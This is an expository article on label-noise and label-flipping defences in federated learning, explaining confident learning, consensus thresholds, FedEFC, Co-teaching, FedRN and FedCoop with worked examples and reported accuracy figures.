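# Consensus label filtering and joint label optimisation as defences in federated learning

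## Federated learning, wrong labels and dishonest clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the term with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but mostly private.

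A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as a photo with the word "cat" attached. In federated learning, the client supplies both the photo and its label, and nobody else can look at either. Some labels will be wrong by accident, and a client may also mislabel examples on purpose.

### One round of training

Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples. Round $t$ then goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of weights $w_t$.
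2. Each chosen client starts from $w_t$ and makes one or more passes over its own data, adjusting the weights to reduce its prediction error. It ends up with its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server and keeps the data.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average is the next global model.

The standard averaging rule, FedAvg, weights each client by its share of the examples:

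$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

If one client holds 300 examples and another holds 100, their models count for 0.75 and 0.25.

The server receives model weights and example counts, but it cannot see the examples, the labels or the training, so it has to take the counts on trust. Updates can still reveal some of the data. McMahan and colleagues point out that, for a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. But such leaks do not let the server check whether a label is right. The same paper puts clients that send corrupted updates outside its scope, and the formula above does not guard against them. Asking clients for their class counts would not be enough either. *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances* (2026) notes that a dataset can look balanced by its counts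 while wrong labels hide the true mix.

Clients' data also differ, because each client holds whatever its users or patients produce rather than a random sample of all the examples. Such data are non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"). Experimenters imitate them by drawing each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions, with a parameter $\alpha$ whose smaller values give more skewed clients. The traffic-sign experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) use values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026), greater skew alone lowered accuracy, and at small $\alpha$ accuracy also swung from round to round because each client's update was heavily biased towards the few classes it held.

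### Describing accidental errors

Label noise means wrong labels that arise without intent. The usual description is a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the given label $j$. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *FedNoisy*, a benchmark for federated learning with wrong labels, define the two standard patterns for $C$ classes and a noise rate $\varepsilon$. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly, so every off-diagonal entry is $\varepsilon/(C-1)$. Asymmetric noise sends all the errors of a class to one particular other class. With cats, dogs and horses (in that order) and $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

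$$T_{\text{sym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.70 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{asym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a true class. In the right-hand matrix, 30% of cats are labelled "dog", 30% of dogs "horse", and 30% of horses "cat".

Asymmetric noise is harder to tolerate than symmetric noise at the same rate. With three classes, correct labels remain the most common until $\varepsilon$ reaches two thirds under symmetric noise, but only until it reaches one half under asymmetric noise.

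In a federation, the matrix can also vary by client. Liang and colleagues distinguish "globalised" noise, where the same matrix applies to every client, from "localised" noise, where each client draws its own noise rate and confuses only the classes it holds. They give the example of a dentist, who may mix up two dental diseases but is unlikely to diagnose lung cancer.

A single matrix per client is still a simplification, since it treats every image of a cat as equally easy to mislabel. *FedLID* (Kang, Hu and Li, 2026) generates more realistic errors by training a moderately accurate network on clean data (about 60% accuracy on the harder image sets) and drawing each wrong label from the classes the network rates most likely for that image.

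### Three kinds of client

Everything in the previous section concerns clients who mean well. The later evidence only makes sense if three cases stay separate.

- **(a) The honest client with accidental errors.** Its labels are partly wrong, in one of the patterns above. It trains as instructed and reports truthfully.
- **(b) The label-flipping client.** It relabels examples deliberately and otherwise follows the protocol. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, describe the standard version: the attacker takes every example of a source class, gives it the label of a target class, leaves the input untouched, and then trains with the same settings as everyone else. It needs no expertise and almost no extra computation.
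- **(c) The Byzantine client.** It may send the server anything at all. It can submit invented model weights, and where a defence asks clients for further information, such as average confidence per class or predictions on shared examples, it can invent that too.

In a transition matrix, (a) and (b) can look alike. An attacker who labels all its horses as cats has a horse row of $(1, 0, 0)$. If such attackers hold 30% of all the horses in the federation and everyone else labels horses correctly, the horse row pooled over all clients is $(0.3, 0, 0.7)$, the same as in the asymmetric example. Pooled totals therefore cannot separate the two cases, but the wrong labels are spread differently across clients. Every client has some in the accidental case, while in the attack a few clients mislabel all their horses.

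That difference is one reason why a method built for (a) may fail on (b). Accidental errors are scattered, so they partly cancel out. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains that early in training wrongly labelled examples push the weights in inconsistent directions and have little total effect, while correctly labelled examples of a class push in the same direction. An attacker's flipped labels also push in a consistent direction. Accidental errors are only partly scattered, since people confuse similar classes far more than dissimilar ones, as the noise model of Kang and colleagues assumes. But an honest annotator does not choose the confusion that would do the most harm. An attacker can relabel fraud as legitimate business and leave every other class alone, in which case overall accuracy may hardly change.

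Attackers can also coordinate. Consensus among clients is informative when most of them are right and their mistakes are roughly independent. For settings where class mixes are equal or mildly skewed, Jebreel and colleagues allow for a coalition of up to half of the clients that hold the source class, all flipping it to the same target. These clients agree perfectly with one another, so a defence that rewards agreement may favour them.

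A label-flipping client that runs a defence as instructed reports truthful statistics about its poisoned data, and these may reveal the poisoning. A Byzantine client can falsify the statistics themselves, reporting those of a clean dataset it does not have.

Researchers do not always distinguish these cases. Liang and colleagues cite label-flipping attackers as one reason for their benchmark, but its label noise is either random or the natural error in datasets collected from the web. Results on the benchmark are therefore evidence about case (a).

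### Cross-entropy, entropy and soft labels

Nearly every method in this field uses the same few quantities. A network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For one photo, the probabilities might be $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for cat, dog and horse.

**Cross-entropy** is the usual training loss. It measures how badly $p$ fits the label $y$:

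$$\ell(y, p) = -\sum_{c} y_c \log p_c .$$

If the given label is "cat", then $y = (1,0,0)$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$. If it is "horse", the loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$.

**Entropy**, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures how uncertain the prediction is and does not use the label. Here it is 0.80. An even split over the three classes would give the maximum, 1.10, and $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ gives 0.11. A low value means the network is confident, but its prediction may still be wrong.

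A **soft label** assigns a probability to each class instead of naming a single class. One way to build it is to blend the given label with the network's prediction. For the photo with the given label "horse", weighting the two equally gives $\tfrac12(0,0,1) + \tfrac12(0.7,0.2,0.1) = (0.35, 0.10, 0.55)$. The cross-entropy against this soft label is 1.55, down from 2.30, so a given label to which the network gives a low probability now has less influence on the weights.

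### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

A large enough network can fit any labels, including random ones, but the order in which it fits them makes wrong labels detectable. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in two standard image datasets with random ones. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then declined as it fitted the noise. They interpret this to mean that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise individual exceptions afterwards.

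In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) use the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, to explain why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Under cross-entropy, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $p - y$. At the start, the network's predictions are uninformative, so these terms are of similar size for all examples and the correctly labelled majority sets the direction. As training continues, the terms for correctly labelled examples shrink. For the photo above with the label "cat", $p - y = (-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, which tends to zero as the network grows more certain. With the label "horse", it is $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$, which *grows* as the network gets better at recognising cats. Eventually the wrong labels dominate the gradient and the network memorises them. Liu and colleagues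 prove that this happens even for a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, so it is not specific to deep networks.

Training too long on wrong labels can greatly reduce test accuracy. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, after re-drawing half of the labels at random. Test accuracy peaked at 84.85% during training and fell to 55.24% by the end.

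This is the basis of the small-loss rule, which treats examples with small losses after brief training as correctly labelled. Gui and colleagues also worked out when the rule should hold. If noise depends only on the true class, an ideally trained network predicts the transition matrix itself. Using $T_{\text{asym}}$ from above, a real cat labelled "cat" has loss $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$, while a horse labelled "cat" has the larger loss $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. The guarantee requires each diagonal entry of $T$ to exceed every other entry in its row and its column, and it covers only comparisons between examples with the *same* given label. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, when asymmetric noise was strong enough to break the diagonal condition, wrong labels could have smaller losses than correct ones.

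The theory addresses accidental noise in one central dataset, but it can also be applied to a label-flipping client. In that client's own data, every horse is labelled "cat", so the relevant entry of $T$ is 1 and the loss of a flipped label is $-\ln 1 = 0$. A client that applies the small-loss rule with a model fitted to its own data would therefore find no wrong labels. A model trained on the whole federation, in which attackers hold 30% of the horses, would still give the flipped label a loss of about 1.20. This is a fair argument for using other clients' knowledge, as long as those clients are honest.

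### Why skewed data weakens the small-loss rule

A high loss can also mean that the network has seen too few examples of a class. In *FedRG*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to loss-based filtering in federated learning. They argue that a client's lopsided data biases its model towards the common classes, so examples of rare classes have high losses whether or not their labels are right. Kang and colleagues raise the same objection and add that hard examples can also have high losses.

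If a clinic has 950 images of a common condition and 50 of a rare one, and its model has so far learned little beyond those frequencies, a correctly labelled rare case has a loss of about $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$. A rare case mislabelled as the common condition has a loss of about $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$. A filter with one loss threshold for all images therefore discards the correctly labelled case and keeps the mislabelled one.

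Ranking losses separately within each given label, as Gui and colleagues recommend, removes part of the problem. It does not help much with the mislabelled case here, which is among 950 images that look no different to such a model. Their guarantee also requires a network close to the ideal one, which takes data to train. When they trained on a quarter, a half or three quarters of their noisy dataset, the gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels narrowed as the data shrank, and the selected examples contained more errors. A federated client typically holds a much smaller dataset than that, with a more unusual mix of classes.

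### Two families of remedy

The following sections describe two kinds of defence. Consensus methods combine statistics, predictions or votes from several clients or models, and flag or replace the labels that disagree. Joint label optimisation treats every label as an unknown and adjusts the estimated labels together with the model's weights, using penalties to keep the estimates from drifting too far from the given labels or remaining uncertain between classes. *Federated learning with noisy labels*, a review by Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction between "selective" correction, which first separates clean labels from suspect ones, and "holistic" correction, which revises them all. Consensus methods and joint optimisation both work on the labels themselves, unlike robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying client models. Both also need a trustworthy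 reference to compare with the given labels, either other clients' reports or the model's own predictions, and a dishonest client can influence either one.

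## Finding wrong labels with class thresholds agreed among clients

A clinic that applies one loss threshold to all its images discards correctly labelled cases of its rare condition. The natural fix is to set a separate threshold for each class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) shows how to set these thresholds for a dataset that one party holds in full. Later work extended the method to federated learning.

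### Confident learning on one dataset

For every example, the method needs the given label and a model's probability for each class. The model must not have trained on that example, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will assign it a high probability. Northcutt and colleagues therefore split the data into four parts, train on three, predict on the fourth, and rotate until they have predictions for every example. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) uses the same method but relies on a classifier from a warm-up phase instead of the rotation.

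Let $X_j$ be the examples with given label $j$, and $p_j(x)$ the model's probability that example $x$ belongs to class $j$. The threshold for class $j$ is the average of that probability over the examples that carry the label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x).$$

If three photos labelled "dog" have dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the threshold for "dog" is their average, 0.7. For any example, the estimated true label is the most probable class among those whose thresholds it reaches. The example is suspect if this estimate differs from its given label. An example that reaches no threshold gets no estimate, which seems right for a blurred photo or a picture of something outside the list of classes.

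Suppose the clinic's partly trained model gives the common condition an average probability of 0.95 on images labelled common, and the rare condition an average of only 0.20 on images labelled rare. For a correctly labelled rare case, it gives 0.30 for rare and 0.70 for common. If the clinic went by the most probable class, it would call this label wrong. With the averages as class thresholds, it keeps the label, because 0.30 is above 0.20 and 0.70 is below 0.95. An image with the same probabilities but labelled common becomes suspect, even though the model gives common the higher probability.

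### The count matrix

Counting the estimates gives a table that Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint; "count matrix" is the plainer name. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples with given label $i$ and estimated true class $j$. Rows are given labels here, whereas the rows of the transition matrix $T$ were true classes. Imagine a client with 50 examples labelled "cat", 30 labelled "dog" and 20 labelled "horse", a fifth of which reach no threshold:

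$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 32 & 8 & 0 \\ 4 & 20 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 10 & 0 \\ 5 & 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix scales up each row so that it sums to the number of examples with that label. In this matrix, an estimated 10 dogs are labelled "cat" and 5 cats are labelled "dog", so the client probably has 45 cats and 35 dogs, rather than the 50 and 30 it has by label. Dividing all entries by 100 gives an estimate of the joint distribution of given and true labels.

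By default, Northcutt and colleagues delete the examples counted in the matrix's off-diagonal cells and train on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost many examples. They also test variants that use the matrix only to decide how many examples to delete, and choose which ones by ranking the probabilities. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the flagged examples are instead candidates for human review. In a federation, only the client that holds the examples could review them.

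### When the thresholds find the right labels

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones under three conditions. First, errors must depend only on the true class, which is also the assumption behind a transition matrix. Second, a label such as "cat" must be more likely on a real cat than on a real member of any other class. Third, the model's probabilities must be close enough to the true error rates.

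The second condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 60 of the cats are labelled "dog" while every dog is labelled correctly. An ideal model gives each cat a probability of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", so its top class is wrong for every cat. But the threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" over the 60 cats at 0.6 and the 100 dogs at 1.0, which is 0.85, and no cat reaches it. The threshold for "cat" is 0.4, which every cat reaches. The method therefore finds all 60 wrong labels, even though most cats are mislabelled.

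The outcome is different if the errors run in a circle, for example if 60% of cats are labelled "dog", 60% of dogs "horse" and 60% of horses "cat", with equal numbers of each animal. Every threshold is then $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.52$. A real cat has a predicted probability of 0.6 for "dog", which is above the threshold, so the method flags the cats with correct labels and approves the ones labelled "dog".

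The third condition leaves some room for error. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.8 and the ideal probability for a mislabelled dog is 0.9, the model's figure can be almost 0.1 too low without changing the result. Systematic overconfidence about one class also does no harm, because it raises that class's threshold along with the probabilities.

A label-flipping attacker also relabels in one direction, as in the cat and dog example. But the proof does not cover a model that the attacker has helped to train, and the experiments concern accidental noise. Northcutt and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 with randomly drawn asymmetric noise at rates of 20%, 40% and 70%, and report higher test accuracy than seven competing methods. Their method also stayed accurate when the errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes, while the competing methods became less accurate. In ImageNet,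 a large photo collection to which they added no label noise, they estimate that 645 images of missiles are labelled as the broader class "projectile".

### What goes wrong on a single client

A client could run all of this alone, but its dataset is usually small. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason methods built for central datasets do badly in federated learning when noise levels differ across clients. Some methods fit a statistical model to each client's losses to tell clean examples from noisy ones. Dong and colleagues observe that these fits can be inaccurate or unstable on a client's limited data. The FedDiv method therefore combines the fitted parameters of all clients.

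A class threshold is an average, so estimating it takes less data than fitting a distribution, but a threshold computed from three examples still depends mostly on chance. A client with no examples labelled "dog" has no threshold for that class, so it can never detect that an example labelled "cat" is really a dog. Missing thresholds are common when clients' class mixes are skewed. They also occur when an attacker relabels every horse as a cat, which leaves the attacker with no threshold for "horse".

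Sharing thresholds addresses both problems. In an early scheme by Tuor and others, which Dong and colleagues describe, all clients filtered their data with one global loss threshold. The threshold came from a model trained on a small clean dataset, so somebody had to have clean data. Confident learning needs no clean examples, so clients can build shared thresholds from the noisy labels they already have.

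### A threshold averaged over clients

*CLC* (consensus-based label correction), by Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2022), brought the count matrix into federated learning and used it to correct labels. The arithmetic below is the simplest version of a shared threshold and does not reproduce CLC's algorithm exactly.

Each client $k$ runs the current global model on its own data. For every class $j$ it computes its threshold $t_{k,j}$ and counts the examples $n_{k,j}$ that carry the label. It sends both numbers to the server, which returns the weighted average:

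$$\bar t_j = \frac{\sum_k n_{k,j}\, t_{k,j}}{\sum_k n_{k,j}} .$$

Since $t_{k,j}$ is an average over $n_{k,j}$ examples, $\bar t_j$ is exactly the threshold that confident learning would compute on the pooled data with the same model. The average over clients should be weighted by the class counts $n_{k,j}$. If it were weighted by total dataset size, a client with thousands of cats and two dogs would dominate the threshold for "dog". For ten classes, a client sends ten thresholds and ten counts on top of its model weights, though the server can work out the client's mix of given labels from the counts.

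Say client A has 20 examples labelled "dog" and a threshold of 0.9, while client B has 80 and a threshold of 0.6. The shared threshold is

$$\bar t_{\text{dog}} = \frac{20 \times 0.9 + 80 \times 0.6}{100} = 0.66 .$$

Client A also has an image labelled "cat" to which the model gives a dog probability of 0.7. A would accept the label under its own threshold of 0.9, but the label is suspect under the shared threshold. "Dog" is also the most probable class, because the other classes share the remaining 0.3. A client that corrects labels would now replace "cat" with the pseudo-label "dog".

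Whether that is an improvement depends on why A's threshold is so high. If A had only three dogs, chance would be a good explanation, and the pooled figure would be the better guide. But A has 20, and an average of 0.9 across that many is hard to attribute to chance if the pool averages 0.66, so something about A is probably different.

A may have used a model trained on its own few images instead of the global model. Such a model may have memorised its labels, which inflates the threshold. In that case, an image that the model was trained on as a "cat" but still scores at 0.7 for "dog" is very likely a dog, and the shared threshold helps.

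The other possibility is that A's dogs are easier to recognise, perhaps because A photographs its animals in a studio while B uses a camera in a dark yard. A real dog at A usually scores about 0.9, so an image that scores 0.7 may be a fluffy cat. In this case A's own threshold was right, and the shared one creates an error. The average causes the opposite error at B. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.63, which is an ordinary score for a dog in the dark yard, is suspect by B's own threshold of 0.6 but passes at the shared threshold of 0.66.

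Averaging the clients' thresholds assumes that a probability of 0.7 means much the same thing for every client. If a class looks different from client to client, as it can for two hospitals with different scanners, the average may not suit any of them. The client with the most examples also has the most influence on the average. Mistakes do more harm if the client corrects labels than if it deletes examples, since wrongly deleting a cat only loses one example, while relabelling it "dog" adds a wrong label. A Byzantine client could also shift a threshold for everyone by making up its numbers.

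### FedEFC: correct the loss and leave the labels alone

Yu, Ahn and Kang (2025), in *FedEFC*, criticise CLC for not explicitly allowing for differences in the clients' data and for depending on a pretrained model for reliable results. The studio and the dark yard illustrate the first problem. The second arises because an untrained network with ten classes gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so all the thresholds are also about 0.1 and the count matrix is meaningless. A network that has already memorised the wrong labels is no better at finding them.

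Their own method therefore begins by looking for the right moment to end its first phase, which consists of ordinary FedAvg rounds. In each round, every participating client also reports the global model's accuracy on its given labels, and the server averages these accuracies. The server ends the phase when the average has not exceeded its previous best for several rounds in a row (three on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and six on the photo datasets). Yu and colleagues call this "prestopping".

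From then on, each participating client builds a count matrix every round, using the current global model and thresholds computed on its own data alone. Yu and colleagues argue that cross-validation is unnecessary because the global model is not specific to any one client's data. That is plausible for their 100 clients, but would be less so for four hospitals that each contribute a large share of the training.

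The client then turns the counts into an estimate $Q_{ij}$ of the probability that an example of true class $j$ carries the given label $i$, and trains with a modified cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, i) = -\log \sum_j Q_{ij}\, p_j(x).$$

This is forward correction, an older technique from central training. The sum is the probability of seeing the label $i$, given the network's prediction and the estimated error rates. If 30% of cats and 70% of dogs are labelled "dog", a photo with predicted probabilities $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ for cat, dog and horse has a $0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.30$ chance of being labelled "dog". The loss for that label is 1.20, where ordinary cross-entropy would give 4.61. Over many cats, 70% of them labelled "cat" and 30% "dog", the ordinary loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.7 and 0.3, whereas the corrected loss is lowest when it predicts "cat" with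 certainty. The network can therefore learn the true classes without the client changing any labels or deleting any data.

All this assumes that $Q$ is correct. Yu and colleagues prove that training with the corrected loss approximates training on clean labels if each client's matrix is close to the true one and has an inverse. Forward correction needs each count divided by the total for its *true* class. In the count matrix above, 8 of the 28 estimated dogs carry the label "cat", which gives 0.29. The paper's formula instead divides by the total for the *given* label, which gives 8 out of 40, or 0.20, the share of "cat" labels that belong to dogs. Anyone implementing the method has to decide which total is meant.

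### How the two uses of the count matrix compare

Yu and colleagues tested only accidental noise. They corrupted the labels before dividing the data among the clients, so all clients share the same pattern of errors. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, for noise concentrated in a few pairs of classes (four fifths of the possible confusions never occur). "Deletion" is confident learning adapted to federated training. They did not run CLC itself, so these figures are not enough to judge how well it works.

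| Method | 20% noise, mild skew | 20% noise, medium skew | 20% noise, strong skew | 40% noise, medium skew | 80% noise, mild skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.57 | 78.49 | 61.27 | 58.42 | 18.75 |
| Deletion | 88.01 | 80.21 | 62.45 | 66.20 | 18.49 |
| Forward correction without counts | 82.76 | 80.62 | 70.80 | 60.61 | 18.61 |
| FedEFC | 88.37 | 86.78 | 70.57 | 85.85 | 29.90 |
| FedAvg on clean labels | 90.74 | 88.93 | 80.43 | 88.93 | 90.74 |

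With mild skew and 20% noise, deletion is about as good as FedEFC. As the skew grows, deletion loses nearly all its advantage over plain FedAvg, and the two methods that correct the loss outperform it. One likely reason is that a client with few classes cannot spare the deleted examples, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

*FedEFC* reports a relative improvement of up to 41.64% over the existing correction method. The largest improvement is at 40% noise with medium skew, where FedEFC reached 85.85% against 60.61%. Elsewhere the gain from counting is much smaller, about six points at 20% noise with mild or medium skew and nothing with strong skew. The large gain also doesn't carry over to the other datasets. In the same 40% noise, medium skew setting, FedEFC reached 71.35% on MNIST, compared with 66.63% for FedAvg and 99.51% with clean labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred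 classes, it reached 47.17%, compared with 38.04% for FedAvg and 67.42% with clean labels.

The result under strong skew matters most for federated learning, and it fits a general concern about estimating error rates client by client. There, a client receives each class with a probability of only 0.2, so it holds about two of the ten classes and most of its count matrix is empty. Yu and colleagues had to reweight the counts by the client's class shares to get a usable estimate. Dong and colleagues likewise note, about another method that learns such matrices, that estimates from limited local data have large errors. FedEFC keeps everything except the model local, which avoids the distortions of a shared threshold but means each client must estimate from a small sample.

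At 80% noise, no method gives a usable classifier. Deletion scored below FedAvg in all three versions of this test, slightly in the one shown and by almost six points in the worst (11.48% against 17.30%). When errors are as concentrated as in the table, a given wrong label is on average about twice as likely as the right one, so the conditions of the proof no longer hold. But deletion also scored below FedAvg when the errors were spread over all classes, where the right label could still have been the most likely one. In that case the problem is probably the model, since a network that classifies only a fifth of its test images correctly is poor at identifying wrong labels.

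## Judging each label by the agreement of several models

A count matrix relies on a single model's probabilities, so a poor model gives poor thresholds. One remedy is to have several models score the same example and keep its label only if, on balance, they support it. This works better when the models make different mistakes.

### Co-teaching: two networks choose examples for each other

The idea comes from centralised training. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks of the same design on one dataset, starting from different random weights. At each step, both networks compute their losses on the same small batch. Each selects the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains on them. A rejected example is unused in that step but can be selected in the next pass over the data.

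The share of each batch that a network keeps during pass $T$ is

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the share of wrong labels and $T_k$ is 10 in the experiments. With 45% wrong labels and batches of 128, each network selects about 99 examples in pass 5 and about 70 from pass 10 onwards. The share starts high because the networks have not yet memorised any wrong labels, and it shrinks before they do.

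The exchange is meant to prevent confirmation bias. If a single network selects its own training data and accepts a horse labelled "cat", training on that label lowers the example's loss and makes the network more likely to accept it again. In Co-teaching, the mistaken choice goes to the other network, which may have given the same label a high loss. Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with a method that keeps only one network. On handwritten digits with 45% asymmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 87.63% accuracy, against 80.88% for the single network. With 50% symmetric noise, the difference was about one percentage point.

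Co-teaching has two problems in federated learning. It requires the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume is known, but in a federation that share differs from client to client. More seriously, both networks learn from the same labels, so if a clinic consistently mistakes one condition for another, both of its networks learn the same mistake, whatever their starting weights. In *FedRN*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2022) ran Co-teaching on 100 clients with different noise rates. Accuracy rose overall, but the models of the noisiest clients remained far behind the rest.

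### FedRN: borrowing models from other clients

FedRN therefore brings in models trained on other clients' labels. The server already receives the clients' models for averaging, and FedRN has it keep copies. Each round, the server sends every participant the global model and one or two saved models from "reliable neighbours".

The server chooses neighbours by two scores, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

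- **Expertise** is the neighbour's accuracy on its own given labels after local training. Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a client with cleaner data should reach a higher accuracy. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the correlation between this accuracy and the client's noise rate had a strength of over 0.93.
- **Similarity** compares the class mixes of two clients without revealing their data. Each client runs its model on the same input of pure random noise and uploads the resulting class probabilities. If two clients' models give similar probabilities, the clients probably hold similar classes.

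Reliability is 0.6 times expertise plus 0.4 times similarity. The client then does the following.

1. It makes a provisional selection of clean examples with its own model, and trains the final layer of each borrowed model on them for one pass. This adapts the borrowed models to the local data.
2. It computes every example's loss under its own model and under each borrowed one. For each model separately, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses, one for low losses and one for high. The fit gives the probability that an example belongs to the low-loss group.
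3. It averages these probabilities over the models, weighted by reliability, and keeps the examples that score above 0.5.
4. It trains the global model on those examples and discards the others for the round.

Suppose a client with very noisy data has an expertise of 0.1. Its similarity to itself is 1, so its own model has a reliability of $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.46$. Two neighbours have reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.80. One of the client's photos has a wrong label that its own model has memorised, so that model gives the label a 0.9 probability of being clean. The neighbours give 0.3 and 0.2. The combined probability is

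$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.9 + 0.86 \times 0.3 + 0.80 \times 0.2}{0.46 + 0.86 + 0.80} = 0.39,$$

and the client drops the example, which it would have kept on its own judgement.

Adapting the borrowed models matters much more than choosing neighbours carefully. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, where clients hold about two classes each and noise rates run from 0 to 80%, test accuracy was 62.94% with two reliable neighbours and 60.11% with two random ones. Without adaptation, accuracy with reliable neighbours fell to 51.36%.

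Measuring expertise by training accuracy can also mislead, because a network can easily fit labels that are wrong. A client that labels every horse as a cat is consistent, so it may truthfully report a high accuracy and look like an expert. A Byzantine client can simply report 100%. Kim and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as one source of wrong labels, but they tested only randomly generated noise and the natural errors in a set of web images.

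A client in FedAvg sends or receives two models per round, and a client in FedRN with two neighbours sends or receives four, the same as in federated Co-teaching. With five local passes, the FedRN client also evaluates its data about twice as often as a FedAvg client.

Kim and colleagues argue that FedRN does not weaken privacy, because the server receives the individual models anyway. But in FedAvg, the other clients receive only averages. In FedRN, a hospital's individual model ends up on a competitor's computer, and a model can reveal something about the data it was trained on. FedRN also cannot be used with encryption schemes that let the server learn only the sum of the clients' models.

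### FedCoop: helpers for detection, then new labels

*FedCoop* (Tam, Li and colleagues, 2023) also sends clients one another's models, but it combines the losses and handles rejected labels differently. It is intended for federations of organisations with good computers and stable connections, rather than for phones.

Each client trains two networks. The larger one is the model that the federation wants in the end. The smaller one only filters labels, and Tam and colleagues limit its size because a small network memorises wrong labels more slowly. To find helpers for client $k$, the server computes for every other client $i$

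$$\text{DIP}(k,i) = \varepsilon_i \sum_{l} \lVert \theta_{k,l} - \theta_{i,l} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of client $i$'s labels that its own filter rejected and $\theta_{i,l}$ are the weights in layer $l$ of its small network. The clients with the lowest values become helpers.

Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a client that reports no wrong labels scores zero and ranks first as a helper for every other client, however different its model is. An attacker could exploit this by reporting $\varepsilon_i = 0$. An honest client can also score zero if its filter misses all its wrong labels.

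The client adds its own loss for each example to the losses under the helpers' models, then fits one mixture of two Gaussians to the sums. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a single model can decide the outcome. For example, losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 6.0 add up to 6.4 even though two of the models accept the label, while three models that accept it might give a total of 0.6. FedRN avoids this by fitting a mixture for each model and then averaging the results, so no model can contribute more than its weight.

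After ten rounds, a second check joins in. It uses features, the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before the class scores. Each client averages the features of its accepted examples class by class, and the server averages these across clients. For an image labelled "cat", the client measures the similarity of its features to the average cat and to the closest class of all. If $d$ is the difference between the two similarities and $p$ is the probability of a clean label from the losses, the client accepts the label when

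$$p + e^{-d} > 1 .$$

Suppose the image has a similarity of 0.9 to the average dog and 0.3 to the average cat. Then $d = 0.6$ and $e^{-d} = 0.55$, so the client rejects "cat" only if $p$ is 0.45 or lower. If the average cat is the closest class, $d = 0$ and $e^{-d} = 1$, so the label passes however high its loss. This protects unusual but correctly labelled images, but it also lets a wrong label through if the class averages are wrong in the same way.

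FedCoop keeps rejected examples and tries to relabel them. For each class, it adds the large network's probability to the image's similarity to the class average, and the class with the highest total becomes the pseudo-label. The network then trains to predict that class from a heavily altered copy of the image. If the highest total is below a set threshold, the example does not affect training for the time being.

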